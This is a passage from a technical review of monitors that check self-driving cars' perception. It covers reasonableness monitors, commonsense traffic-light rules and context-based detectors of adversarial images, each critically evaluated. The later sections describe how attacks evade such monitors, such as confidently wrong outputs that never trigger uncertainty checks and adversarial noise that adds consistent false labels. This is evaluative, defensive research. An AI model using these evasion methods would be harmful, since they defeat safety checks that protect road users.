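|---|---|---|
| 50 unreasonable | 42 | 8 |
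| 50 reasonable | 10 | 40 |

Recall was therefore 84% and specificity 80%. With only 50 sentences of each kind, either figure could easily be ten percentage points off. Even so, a false-alarm rate anywhere near 20% rules out most uses on the road. If one description in a thousand were wrong, and the monitor caught 84% of those, only about one alarm in 240 would be real.

The parser caused four of the 18 mistakes and ConceptNet caused the other 14. In one of the ConceptNet mistakes, the monitor classified "a hamburger crossing the street" as reasonable because a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own. ConceptNet contained the links "hamburger IsA food" and "food IsA animal", which together imply that a hamburger is an animal. Either link might look acceptable to a contributor who was thinking of a particular case, since some food is animal.

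Gilpin comments, fairly, that the monitor's reasoning was sound and its judgement wrong. A better reasoner would not have helped much, because most of the failures came from faulty knowledge. ConceptNet is far too large for anyone to check every chain of links that a sentence might set off. Deleting "food IsA animal" would fix the hamburger error, but other bad chains would still have to be discovered in use.

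These figures come from sentences that Gilpin wrote herself, knowing how the monitor worked. She based them on interviews with potential customers, and they vary in verb, subject, object and context. None of them were produced by a perception system.

The monitor made no mistakes on the 24 vehicle-action cases, which covered every combination of four traffic-light states (red, yellow, green or none), three motions (forward, turn or stop) and a pedestrian who was either present or absent. The perfect score shows that the rules gave the intended answers for these combinations. It does not measure how well the monitor would work on a real road, where a pedestrian may be half hidden or about to step off the kerb. Gilpin expected a deployed version to need more complex rules.

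The monitor must also explain its verdicts, and Gilpin tested these explanations separately. She recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and asked them to rate 40 explanations from 1 (not convincing) to 5 (very convincing). Half of the explanations were about scenes and half were about vehicle plans. The average rating was 3.94. People rated explanations of "reasonable" verdicts slightly higher than those of "unreasonable" ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

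A convincing explanation is useful to an engineer working out why a car stopped, but it is much weaker evidence that the car was right to stop. The raters judged whether the text persuaded them, without a camera image to check it against. For example, the explanation that a storm can push a tree into a car is convincing whether or not there was a tree.

Gilpin recognises this problem in her thesis. She had not run the monitor on machine-written captions, and she explained that this would be difficult because wrong captions are often reasonable descriptions of a different scene from the one in the image. Such captions are plausible errors in the terms used here. If a network captions a picture of an empty road as "a woman crosses the street", the monitor passes the caption because the actor is a person and people can move.

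This limit matters more than the 18 mistakes. Cleaning up ConceptNet could bring the score on the 100 sentences close to 100%, but the monitor would still accept a sensible caption of the wrong scene. And if the network omits a woman who is in the scene, there may be no false sentence to check. To catch such errors, a monitor has to compare the description with other evidence about the same scene.

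### One monitor for each subsystem

Gilpin's larger system, Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), brings in that other evidence. She modelled it on human organisations, in which committees do specialised work and a supervisor steps in when they disagree. The simplified car in the thesis has one committee for vision, one for lidar, and one called tactics for braking, steering and power.

Vision produces labels, lidar produces thousands of distance measurements, and the brakes produce a log of numbers, so ADE first translates each output into simple statements, such as "this object is large and moving". A separate reasonableness monitor then checks each committee's statements against its own rules and gives reasons for its verdict. If the results conflict, a component called the synthesizer determines which committee to trust.

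The synthesizer ranks its goals in a fixed order: the passenger's safety, the passenger's feeling of safety, comfort, and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first. It rests on two definitions, which can be written as follows for an object *x* and two successive moments *s* and *t*:

threat(*x*, *s*) ⇔ moving(*x*, *s*) and near(*x*, *s*) and large(*x*, *s*)

safe(*s*, *t*) ⇐ same speed and direction at *s* and *t*, and no threat at *s* or *t*

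The speed and direction are rough descriptions such as "fast" and "forward", so small changes don't matter. When one committee reports something that meets the definition of a threat, its report takes priority over inconsistent output from another committee.

This sensibly biases the system toward avoiding anything large, close and moving, even when it is unsure what the object is. But all three conditions have to hold, so a fire engine parked across the lane is not a threat under this definition, and neither is a small animal that runs into the road. People outside the car count only as possible threats to the passenger. The thesis calls the conditions in the second definition sufficient for the passenger's safety, but a practical system would need broader ones.

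### Replaying the Tempe crash

Gilpin and her colleagues tested ADE on the Tempe crash by recreating the crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They based the recreation on the NTSB's preliminary report, although the final report had come out the year before the thesis.

Gilpin did two parts of the replay by hand. CARLA could not simulate a person walking with a bicycle, so she added noise to the lidar data to make the detected object as long as a bicycle. She also entered the vision output herself instead of running a vision system on the simulated images. Her labels alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, as the preliminary report had described.

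The three monitors then gave these verdicts:

| Committee | Verdict | Reason | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Unreasonable | A vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object have nothing in common except their location | Discount the labels |
| Lidar | Reasonable | A large object is moving | Avoid it |
| Tactics | Reasonable | The car has driven fast and straight for ten seconds | Proceed |

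Lidar and tactics recommended opposite actions. The lidar report met the definition of a threat, so the synthesizer followed it and concluded that the car should "veer and slow down". The vision system's labels were inconsistent, but the synthesizer kept the fact that they all referred to the same place, which supported the lidar's report that something was there.

ADE is right to discard a confused label and keep the object. Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it changed her label. The replay shows that a few written rules are enough to reach ADE's conclusion, provided the monitor receives the facts in the form Gilpin gave them.

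It is much less clear that they would have done so in the real car. The rule depends on a report that the object is moving, and Uber's software kept losing that information. According to the NTSB's final report, the software assigned some of its changing labels to lidar detections, so the real disagreement was not simply between inconsistent vision and consistent lidar. ADE would have needed its own tracking of the raw lidar data to reach the same verdict.

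Gilpin analysed the logs after the simulation had finished, so it is unclear from the replay how early a moving car would have received the advice. Whether the advice was good depends on that timing. The synthesizer recommended veering because the car was "traveling too fast to suddenly stop", and the thesis includes a general rule against sudden stops at high speed. But the NTSB estimated that a driver who braked as hard as possible two seconds before impact could have stopped. Four seconds before impact, braking in a straight line would have been simpler and safer than swerving.

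A replay of one known crash also can't measure how often the same rules would tell a car to swerve for a harmless shrub.

### Scrambled labels

For a quantitative test, Gilpin used nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore in which people have labelled objects and drawn boxes around them. The labels had been checked by hand and had no errors to find, so she added errors to about half of the objects in each frame, chosen at random. Some objects got the wrong label, such as a pedestrian labelled as a traffic cone. Others kept their label but had an error of up to two standard deviations added to their size.

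She ran the test ten times on a small part of the collection with 18,538 labelled objects. With the safety ranking, ADE was right about 93.5% of them, compared with 85.6% when it simply reported every alarm from every monitor. The thesis lists 4.8% false positives and 1.7% false negatives for the better version. Those figures look like error rates, but they are shares of all the objects, as is clear from the fact that they add up to 100% with the correct ones. Only about half of the objects were altered and half left alone, so each figure has to be roughly doubled to give the miss rate or the false-alarm rate:

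| Version of ADE | Correct | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Fixed preference for one subsystem | 88.9% | 6.4% | 15.8% |
| Safety ranking | 93.5% | 3.4% | 9.6% |

In the version shown in the middle row, the synthesizer always followed one subsystem, which Gilpin had picked arbitrarily. That alone removed most of the misses. The safety ranking removed some more, but its clearer effect was to cut false alarms by over a third.

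A recall of about 97% is impressive, but the false-alarm rate of 9.6% is still a problem because a car has to identify so many objects. One frame in the thesis contains 69 labelled objects. If all 69 labels were correct and that rate still applied, the monitor would wrongly flag six or seven of them. If one label in a thousand were wrong, about 1% of the alarms would be real.

The inserted errors also differ from real ones because some of the size errors were tiny. Recording a car as a few centimetres too wide is hardly an error, so passing it shouldn't count as a failure of the monitor. Gilpin notes that both kinds of mistake fall towards zero when the size errors are much larger.

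The random label errors, however, were probably easier to catch than a neural network's errors. A network is more likely to confuse things that look alike, such as a van and a small truck, than to call a car a pedestrian. The monitor also had correct sizes to check the labels against. When Gilpin changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone", the hand-drawn box kept its correct size, so the monitor could flag the cone as too tall. In a working car, the perception system estimates the size too. If it mistakes a person for a cone, it may also draw a cone-sized box, and then the label and the size would agree.

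### The cone that was a pedestrian

That example comes from the thesis's sample output. The object was an adult pedestrian, fairly close to the car and to its right. ADE received the label "traffic cone" and correctly flagged it as unreasonable because the object was too tall. The output then ended with "Ignoring objects detected to the right," which would include the pedestrian.

The monitor caught the error but dangerously recommended ignoring everything on the right, where there was a person. In a second sample, the label was changed from car to pedestrian. ADE correctly flagged this pedestrian as too wide and too deep, but again recommended ignoring objects to the right.

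This advice was not controlling a car, and the sentence may just be a clumsy template for "discount the vision system here". Elsewhere the thesis explicitly says that a system should not completely disregard a report judged unreasonable, and ADE followed that principle in the Tempe replay. But if an engineer connected this output to a planner, the resulting system would sometimes drop a pedestrian from the scene because it had detected an error in the pedestrian's label. A scrambled-label test doesn't penalise this, since it counts the alarm as a success.

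An alarm about a label should only change the object's type to unknown, unless separate evidence suggests that the detection itself is wrong. In this case, the car would have slowed down for an unidentified adult-height object, which is close to what it should have done for the adult.

### Later work

Gilpin had also planned a test on the mistakes of real perception models, using the leading entries in nuScenes' public competitions. She left it for future work because most of the entries' code was not public, the code she could find needed major changes to run on nuScenes, and she found no pretrained model for the competition tasks.

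Testing seems to have gone no further. *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal, 2021) presented ADE to a wider audience and again left other evaluations of errors to later work. Gilpin, by then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, restated the programme in *Accountability Layers* (2023) and extended its aims to other kinds of machine, but reported no new test results.

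Gilpin's talk *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures*, from her time there, explains part of the difficulty. Data on failures is unavailable, and researchers can't ethically collect it by driving into dangerous situations. Simulated failures are hard to make realistic, so her group began to generate dangerous scenes by altering existing recordings. The talk also includes an example in which the monitor accepts a real nuScenes label of an adult pedestrian because the recorded size is about right for an adult. Since that label was correct, the example shows how the method works but doesn't test whether it catches errors.

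The talk includes a harder case, a truck carrying traffic lights as cargo. The label "traffic light" is correct, but the desired explanation is that these lights are unlit and move at the same speed as the truck, so they are not signals that a driver should obey. To detect this semantic anomaly, a monitor would need information about how the lights move and how they relate to the truck.

*Frame-Based Scenes Understanding* (Liu and Gilpin, 2025) returned to structured descriptions of driving scenes. As of September 2026, no title on Gilpin's publication list refers to a test of reasonableness monitors on a perception model's own errors. The 84% recall on invented sentences and the 97% on scrambled labels are therefore still the main measurements of this design, and neither is an estimate of the share of real misperceptions it would catch.

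## Inferring a missed red light from the behaviour of other cars

Gilpin never got to test her monitors on a trained perception model's mistakes. A group at the University of Texas at Dallas has since run such a test in simulation. Its monitor uses the behaviour of other cars to check the camera network's report of whether the light ahead is red. If the network reports no red light while a stream of cars crosses in front, either the report is wrong or several drivers are breaking the law at once.

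Keegan Kimbrell and three colleagues describe the system in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*. When the perception system's output conflicts with the rules, the system overwrites that output rather than only raising an alarm.

### From crossing cars to a red light

Six cameras on the car's roof feed a neural network that produces an overhead view of the surroundings, covering a square 100 metres across. Another network assigns each vehicle in this view one of six manoeuvres: following its lane, changing lane to the left or right, or, at an intersection, going straight, turning left or turning right. A separate detector classifies whether a red light in the front camera's image applies to the car.

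A clustering algorithm then groups vehicles that began the same manoeuvre at nearly the same place within a 20-second window. Two vehicles are enough to form a cluster. The rules rely mainly on clusters because a single crossing car might be running a red light itself.

In plain words, the main rule works like this:

1. Facts: there is an intersection ahead, a cluster of cars is going straight across it, and our car is not part of the cluster.
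2. Default: cars that cross together have a green light, and crossing directions never have green at the same time.
3. Conclusion: our light is red.
4. Comparison: the detector reports no red light, so the system changes its answer to red.

There are only two possible answers here, so rejecting one leaves the other, whereas rejecting 85 in the speed-limit example did not reveal the true limit.

The rule in step 2 is a default rule, so its conclusion stands unless a further fact overturns it. Kothawade and colleagues give the example that a moving car normally has a driver inside, unless it turns out to be a robotaxi. In the Dallas system, several cars changing lane at the same spot suggests that something is blocking the road, unless there is an intersection nearby, where drivers change lanes anyway. Logic programs of this kind assume that an exception does not apply unless the facts show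 that it does. The programmer therefore doesn't have to list everything that is normal about a scene, but if the perception system misses the intersection, the program will infer an obstacle that isn't there.

AUTO-DISCERN, proposed in 2021 by Kothawade and colleagues from the same department, used 35 such rules to choose driving actions. The rules take the posted speed limit as given, but the paper also sketches a sanity check for the taped 35 mph sign. The car would obey the lower of the posted limit and a reasonable limit for the surroundings, unless something marks the place as abnormal. With a reasonable limit of 45 mph, a car that misread the sign as 85 would drive at 45, which is still 10 mph too fast but far less dangerous. Kothawade and colleagues report that AUTO-DISCERN decided correctly in every case where a machine-learning system had failed, but they do not say how many cases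 there were. On real driving images, which people had annotated by hand, they measured only running time.

### Eight recordings

The Dallas group tested the traffic-light rules in CARLA, the simulator that Gilpin had used, with 100 or 200 other vehicles in each of four simulated towns. The last column below gives the accuracy of a program that ignores the cameras and always answers "red". This column is not in the paper but was calculated from the published figures.

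| Town, vehicles | Accuracy, detector alone | Accuracy with rules | Red frames found, detector alone | Red frames found with rules | Accuracy of always answering "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 100 | 47.9% | 85.5% | 14% | 99% | 56% |
| 1, 200 | 76.3% | 83.9% | 41% | 73% | 24% |
| 2, 100 | 24.5% | 66.7% | 5% | 66% | 78% |
| 2, 200 | 50.7% | 84.2% | 15% | 94% | 50% |
| 3, 100 | 40.8% | 55.0% | 5% | 63% | 56% |
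| 3, 200 | 25.7% | 81.3% | 10% | 84% | 81% |
| 4, 100 | 35.2% | 40.6% | 8% | 21% | 68% |
| 4, 200 | 62.7% | 69.3% | 12% | 32% | 32% |

The 85.5% in the top row is probably a misprint. The precision and recall in the same row imply 95.5%, and *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Kimbrell, 2025), an earlier account of the project, reports the same figure.

The rules improved accuracy in every recording, but the detector was very weak. It was wrong more often than right in five of the eight recordings, and it found fewer than half of the red frames in every one. The group had added bad weather, and the detector's training data did not include the kind used in the Town 1 recordings. With 100 vehicles in Towns 2, 3 and 4, the program that always answers "red" would have beaten the detector and rules combined.

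The published percentages are precise enough to infer the likely counts. The smallest counts that fit are about 2,500 frames, nearly 1,500 of them with a red light. The detector missed the red light in about 1,350 of those frames, and the rules recovered about 780 (58%). The rules also roughly doubled the false reds, from 11% to 22% of the frames without a red light. Most of the added false reds came from two recordings. In Town 3 with 100 vehicles, the combined system wrongly reported red in 70 of the 126 frames without a red light. A false red is less dangerous than a missed one, but a car that stops at a green light can be hit from behind. The frames are far from independent, since a single wait at a light produces many of them.

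The rules can correct a frame only if it contains other cars to reason from, which limits their coverage. In Town 4, with 100 vehicles, the system still missed four out of five red frames. Kimbrell reported the rules' own accuracy separately for the two Town 1 recordings, counting only frames to which they applied. With 200 vehicles, the rules were right on all of those frames, but the combined system reached only 83.9% over the whole recording. That earlier version used a simpler rule, which took any cluster moving across the intersection to mean a missed red light. The 2026 version added a rule about a stopped car in front, three more towns, and the use of uncertainty described below.

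Always trusting the rules would make a good detector less accurate, contrary to the group's conclusion that adding them will always improve on the detector. Suppose the rules are right in 95% of the frames they apply to, about what the group reports for the better cases, and the detector is right in 99%, with unrelated errors. The two disagree in about 6% of frames, and in those the rules are right only 16% of the time. Overwriting the detector every time would lower accuracy from 99% to 95%. With a detector that is right 48% of the time, as in Town 1, the rules are right in 95% of the disagreements. Always trusting the rules therefore suits the experiment much better than it would suit a car with a competent detector.

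### A perfect score with no clear road

The obstacle results look much better. In four recordings from Town 3, a stopped vehicle blocked a lane. The detector alone picked it up in 23% to 93% of frames, depending on how visible it was to the cameras. With the rules added, the system scored 100% in all four recordings.

However, every frame in these recordings contained an obstruction, and every recording contained a collective lane change. A program that always answered "obstacle" would also have scored 100%. Precision, the share of reported obstacles that are real, was bound to be perfect too, because false alarms were impossible without frames of clear road. The test usefully confirms that the rule fires when its conditions hold, but it does not measure specificity, the share of clear-road frames in which the rule correctly reports no obstacle.

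This gap is more serious because the paper treats an obstacle as the only explanation when a group of vehicles changes lane far from any intersection. Drivers also change lane together to pass a slow lorry or because their lane is about to end. Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021) started from this ambiguity when they designed the method in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*. They note that a driver moving at a steady speed may be in traffic or on an empty road. Their system takes one second of a driver's motion and produces several possible maps of the area ahead of that driver, each with a probability. On recordings from a real intersection without traffic lights, it outperformed simpler methods of inferring the state of the road from drivers' behaviour. A monitor built that way could slow the car a little after a group lane change, without adding a definite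 obstacle to the scene.

### Calling the rules only when the detector is unsure

AUTO-DISCERN runs its logic rules on every frame, which took 0.4 seconds on average for a city frame and almost 0.9 at worst on an ordinary laptop processor. The Dallas group therefore tried a variant that runs the rules only when the perception system's uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

The uncertainty comes from evidential deep learning, a method introduced by Sensoy, Kandemir and Kaplan (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. An ordinary network outputs a probability for each label. An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence *e* for each label, from which two quantities follow. In the version that Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) set out, with *C* possible labels:

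α = *e* + 1 for each label, and *S* = the sum of all the α

probability of a label = its α ÷ *S*

unfamiliarity = *C* ÷ *S*

Suppose the network outputs 18 units of evidence for "not red" and none for "red". The α values are 19 and 1, so the probability of "not red" is 95% and the unfamiliarity is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1. With no evidence for either label, the probability is 50% and the unfamiliarity is 1. A low top probability suggests an ambiguous image, and the group used it as the trigger for traffic lights. High unfamiliarity suggests an object unlike anything in the training data, and the group used that as the trigger for obstacles.

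For the traffic-light test, the researchers added noise to the detector and made new recordings in four towns. Accuracy rose from 61–79% to 83–96%. The sample was again small, probably about 350 frames in all. The likely counts imply that the rules recovered about 70% of the missed red frames without adding any false reds. This is better than the result for the always-active rules, although the recordings are different and only about 56 frames had no red light. The researchers also set the threshold as a percentage of the average uncertainty over the whole recording, which would not be available in advance to a car in traffic.

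The obstacle test used animals that the network had not been trained on. The detector alone found none of them, while the variant found 29% in one town and 33% in the other, with no false alarms. These percentages could come from as few as two frames out of seven and two out of six, so the difference between the towns is not meaningful. According to the paper, the layer used the uncertainty value itself to identify the animals. If so, this test shows little about reasoning from other drivers' behaviour.

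The group blames the misses on the uncertainty estimate, which often failed to trigger the rules. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, some of them from the same laboratory, supports that explanation. They tested five ways of estimating uncertainty, partly in CARLA with deer as the unfamiliar object. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well a network finds the deer without false alarms, an evidential network with the same overhead-view design scored 0.002. After training with bears, horses, cows and elephants as unfamiliar examples, it scored 0.147, and an improved training method raised that to 0.204. The estimate works much better when the designers can roughly predict what kind of unfamiliar object will appear.

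### Confident errors

An uncertainty trigger, like a confidence threshold, fails when an attack makes the network confidently wrong. If an attack on a red light yields 98 units of evidence for "not red" and none for "red", the probability of "not red" is 99% and the unfamiliarity is 0.02. A clear, familiar green light would produce similar values, so the system doesn't call the rules, even if a dozen cars are crossing in front of it.

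*Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb et al., 2025) shows that printed patterns can make a detector classify a red light as green.

Sensoy and colleagues reported that their evidential network resisted attacks better than others on two image collections. But *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) found that models of this family, with standard training, do not reliably flag attacked images, and that an attack can make them confident about unfamiliar data. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, call this a silent failure, because the system makes a confident mistake and nothing prompts it to fall back on anything else. They found that several training methods meant to make networks harder to fool also made the uncertainty estimates worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own method, which trains an evidential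 network on attacks aimed at its evidence, improved both robustness and uncertainty estimates in image classification tests. It makes confident errors rarer, but an attack that still succeeds with high confidence would not set off the trigger.

Rules that run all the time don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on the detector's confidence. Running them selectively saves computing time but loses protection against the errors an attacker is most likely to cause.

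### Shared cameras

The other drivers see the light for themselves, so glare on our car's camera cannot affect how they behave. But the rules still rely on our car's cameras to detect that behaviour. The Dallas rules use everything the perception system reports except the state of the light. Heavy rain that hides a red light may also hide the cars crossing beneath it, causing a common-mode failure.

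If the perception system misses the crossing cars, no cluster forms and the rules don't fire, so the car is no worse off than without them. If it misjudges a manoeuvre or misses an intersection that should count as an exception, the rules may overwrite a correct report. An attack on the light alone causes none of these errors, and always-active rules should help most in that case.

An earlier system reduced the overlap by using a different sensor. Parr, Khatri and colleagues (2021), in *Agent-Aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles*, combined a camera's reading of the light with vehicle positions from lidar, which glare does not affect. Their model assigns a probability to each possible state of the lights and updates it using both the camera's reading and the movement of every relevant car, on the assumption that drivers mostly obey the law.

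Parr and colleagues tested the method on 21 scenes from real roads. When the light was visible, adding the other cars raised accuracy from 88.1% to 90.2%. When the light was completely hidden, accuracy using only the other cars was 74%. The 74% figure is probably a better guide than the Dallas figures to how well traffic indicates the light's state on a real road, though it is still somewhat favourable because people had labelled the vehicle positions.

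### When other drivers mislead

Drivers take time to react when a light changes. In one scene that Parr and colleagues describe, the first driver moved two seconds after the light turned green. The Dallas system's memory adds to the delay, since cars that crossed 15 seconds ago can still count as a cluster after the light has changed. The group left the first few frames after each change to green out of its evaluation of the rules so that a new cluster could form, but a car on the road has to make decisions during those seconds too.

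The opposite error occurs at the end of a green light. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes a system that labels lights in driving recordings by the movement of traffic. The system can wrongly infer a green light when drivers are still clearing the intersection after the light has turned red. Right turns are also unreliable evidence of a green light, because many American intersections allow them on red, so Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) leave out right-turning cars in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*.

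Yan and colleagues applied their method to more than 360,000 real scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The method replaces a recorded light only when the evidence from traffic exceeds a set level of confidence, and it rejects any combination of lights that would give green to conflicting directions. The share of scenes in which some vehicle appeared to run a red light fell from 15.7% to 2.9%. This result is partly circular, because the method chooses lights to fit the same movements used to measure the improvement. In a simulated intersection where the true lights were known, the method was right 96% to 98% of the time. However, it also uses traffic movements up to one second after the moment in question, which are available in a recording but not to a car as it drives.

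A stopped car is weaker evidence about the light than a stream of moving cars, because it may have broken down or its driver may be waiting for a pedestrian. The Dallas rule that infers a red light from a stopped car in front could have caused some of the false reds in Towns 2 and 3, though the paper does not separate them by rule. Sometimes most drivers are wrong, like the four who passed the stopped school bus in Austin before the Waymo car did.

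Kimbrell and colleagues say their system is meant to handle malfunctioning traffic signals, among other situations, but in their experiments the signals worked and the detector misread them. When a signal fails, as many did in San Francisco's power cut, drivers often take turns as they would at a four-way stop. At a busy intersection, two cars will nearly always have crossed within the last 20 seconds, so the rule would keep indicating a red light and the car would repeatedly give up its turn.

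## Checks on which objects belong together, and attacks that respect them

People wrote most of the rules in the last two sections by hand, one situation at a time. A monitor can instead learn from photographs which objects usually appear together, and flag a reported object that doesn't fit the rest of the scene. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built such a monitor to catch adversarial inputs. A year later, several of the same researchers published an attack that got past it most of the time.

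### From a region to an alarm

The monitor works with Faster R-CNN, a common two-stage object detector. The first stage proposes regions of the picture that may contain an object, often several for the same object. The second stage labels each region with an object class or as background. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows this detector completely and wants it to mislabel a real object, miss a real object, or detect an object that isn't there.

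For each region, the monitor builds what the researchers call a context profile.

1. It connects every region to every other region, and to one extra point that stands for the whole picture.
2. It starts from the detector's own description of the region, a list of numbers that mostly reflects appearance.
3. It updates this description with information from the other regions and from the whole picture. A learned weighting, based on position, size and which things tend to occur together, sets how much each other region contributes.
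4. It records how the update went. Two kinds of "gate" control each update: a reset gate sets how much of the old description to drop, and an update gate sets how much to carry over.

The profile combines the description with the gate settings:

*x* = [*r*, *u*₁, *u*₂, *g*₁, *g*₂]

Here *r* is the region's description, the *u* terms are the update gates and the *g* terms are the reset gates. There is one gate of each type for the whole picture and one for the other regions. The gates capture four kinds of relation: whether regions on the same object agree with each other, whether objects appear with their typical companions at typical sizes and distances, whether an object suits its immediate background, and whether it suits the scene as a whole. In training, the researchers randomly blanked parts of the descriptions to make the network rely more on the surroundings.

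The alarm comes from autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input into a much shorter code and then rebuild the input from it. The code can hold only the regularities of the training data, so the network rebuilds familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt version.

Li and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each class of object, because they found that each class has an almost unique profile. A single autoencoder trained on everything would probably rebuild a stop sign's profile well whatever the detector had called it, since it would have met many stop signs. With one per class, the reported label selects the autoencoder, and the monitor raises an alarm when

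error(*x*, *A*<sub>c</sub>(*x*)) > threshold

where *c* is the reported label and *A*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) is the profile as rebuilt by the autoencoder for that label. If the detector calls a horse a sofa, the sofa autoencoder has to rebuild the profile of a horse in a field, and the error is large. An extra autoencoder for background serves to catch hidden objects. Training needs only clean pictures, so the monitor doesn't depend on examples of past attacks.

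### The scores of 2020

The researchers tested the monitor on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, public collections of everyday photographs with 20 and 80 object classes respectively. The score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked region has a higher reconstruction error than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison method, FeatureSqueeze, ignores context. It reduces the picture's colour depth and smooths its detail, then checks whether the label changes.

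| Attack | VOC, context monitor | VOC, FeatureSqueeze | COCO, context monitor | COCO, FeatureSqueeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, faint noise | 0.938 | 0.724 | 0.959 | 0.681 |
| Hidden object, faint noise | 0.981 | 0.620 | 0.984 | 0.682 |
| Invented object, faint noise | 0.869 | 0.597 | 0.886 | 0.578 |
| Wrong label, stickers | 0.973 | 0.779 | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| Hidden object, stickers | 0.976 | 0.661 | 0.968 | 0.687 |
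| Invented object, stickers | 0.970 | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.540 |

Nine of the twelve scores are above 0.95, and the monitor beat FeatureSqueeze by more than 20% on every row. The researchers added the stickers to the image files instead of printing them. This favours the attacker, because a real sticker has to work as the light and viewing angle change.

Much of this success seems to come from detecting that a region doesn't look like its label, and it is less clear how much came from context. The gates never added more than 0.08 to the score of a version that used only the region descriptions. A simple table of which classes occur together scored between 0.55 and 0.81 on wrong labels. On COCO, the monitor scored 0.976 against faint noise that changed the label of a lone object, even though there was no other object to compare it with, and 0.891 in pictures with four objects. The two sources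 of evidence are hard to separate completely, because the detector's description of a region already includes information from the area around it.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, measure more cleanly how much the other objects in a scene help to detect an attack. Their monitor receives only the detector's output, not the picture. It turns this output into a sentence in which each word is a label plus one of nine positions, such as "bus, upper left". A language model trained on such sentences then hides each word in turn and estimates how likely it is given the others. The picture's score is the lowest of these estimates.

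This monitor works with any detector because it needs only labels and rough positions. It scored 0.84 to 0.90 on wrong labels and invented objects, so labels alone carry much information. But for hidden objects on COCO it scored 0.55, close to guessing. COCO pictures contain 7.7 objects on average, and removing one usually leaves an ordinary scene.

### Stop signs, bowls and speed limits

Li and colleagues introduce their idea with a stop sign that stickers cause a detector to read as a speed-limit sign. They tested a similar case with 1,000 altered stop signs from COCO, all of which the detector got wrong. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of clean regions, the monitor caught 54% of the altered signs. It caught 74% when the false-alarm rate was 1% and 93% when it was 10%. FeatureSqueeze caught none at 1%.

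These false-alarm rates are per region, and a picture contains many regions. If a scene had 100 regions and the errors were independent, a rate of 0.1% would produce at least one false alarm in about 10% of clean pictures, and a rate of 1% would do so in 63%. Errors in overlapping regions are probably correlated, which would lower both figures.

The researchers also did not test the case that motivated the experiment, in which a stop sign is mistaken for another road sign. Most COCO classes had too few usable examples to train an autoencoder, so they used background and eleven classes: person, car, chair, dining table, bowl, cat, cow, zebra, giraffe, elephant and stop sign. They tested only false labels from this list, which has no other road sign.

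Suppose an attack makes the detector label a stop sign as a bowl. The region's profile reflects a pole, a road, some cars and a crossing, but the label sends it to the bowl autoencoder. That autoencoder was trained on profiles reflecting tables, plates and kitchens, so it reconstructs this one poorly and the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose the false label is "speed limit". An autoencoder for that class would have learned from metal signs on poles beside roads with cars, and the stop sign's profile has all of these. Li and colleagues argue that a zebra crossing or a street nameplate would still reveal the error, since speed-limit signs rarely stand at junctions. That may be true, but the difference between a junction and another stretch of road is much finer than the difference between a street and a kitchen.

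McAfee's taped sign would be even harder to catch, because the tape doesn't change anything around the sign. If all speed-limit signs share one class, a reading of 85 fits the scene as well as the correct speed would. To flag it, the monitor would need a separate class for each number and enough photographs of each to learn that 85 signs appear on open highways.

### False labels that fit

An attacker who knows about the check can choose a false label that suits the scene, or change the rest of the scene to suit the label. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, attacked the 2020 monitor this way. Their attack searches for faint noise that makes the detector report the label the attacker wants while keeping the autoencoders' reconstruction errors low.

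The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded. Each figure in the last two columns is the share of attempts that fooled the detector multiplied by the share of those that also passed the monitor.

| Attack | Ordinary attack, no monitor | Ordinary attack, monitor on | Adaptive attack, monitor on |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, wrong label | 97% | 19% | 80% |
| VOC, hidden object | 99% | 30% | 86% |
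| VOC, invented object | 91% | 39% | 66% |
| COCO, wrong label | 93% | 11% | 73% |
| COCO, hidden object | 97% | 11% | 69% |
| COCO, invented object | 78% | 15% | 57% |

The monitor stopped most attacks that were not designed to evade it and a minority of those that were. These results came from a strict setting that flagged one clean picture in ten, far too many for a car. A more practical setting would have let more attacks through.

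In the main test, the attacker had full access to both the detector and the monitor. In a second test, the attacker knew the monitor's design but had no access to the trained monitor, and had to train a private copy on similar pictures. This hardly affected wrong-label attacks on VOC, where the overall success rate was 81%, and it lowered the rate on COCO from 73% to 64%. Keeping the trained monitor secret would therefore not protect it much.

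In one example, the attacker wanted the detector to label a parked car as a television. The noise that achieved this also made the detector report part of the car park as a table. The attacker's program added the table without being instructed to, because a television beside a table gives a more familiar profile than a television alone.

Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, made this kind of planning explicit. The system they attacked accepts a list of labels only if every pair has appeared together in at least one training picture, so a boat beside a stop sign fails. An attacker who wants the system to label a crosswalk as a boat therefore also makes it label the stop sign as water, and the list "person, boat, water" passes.

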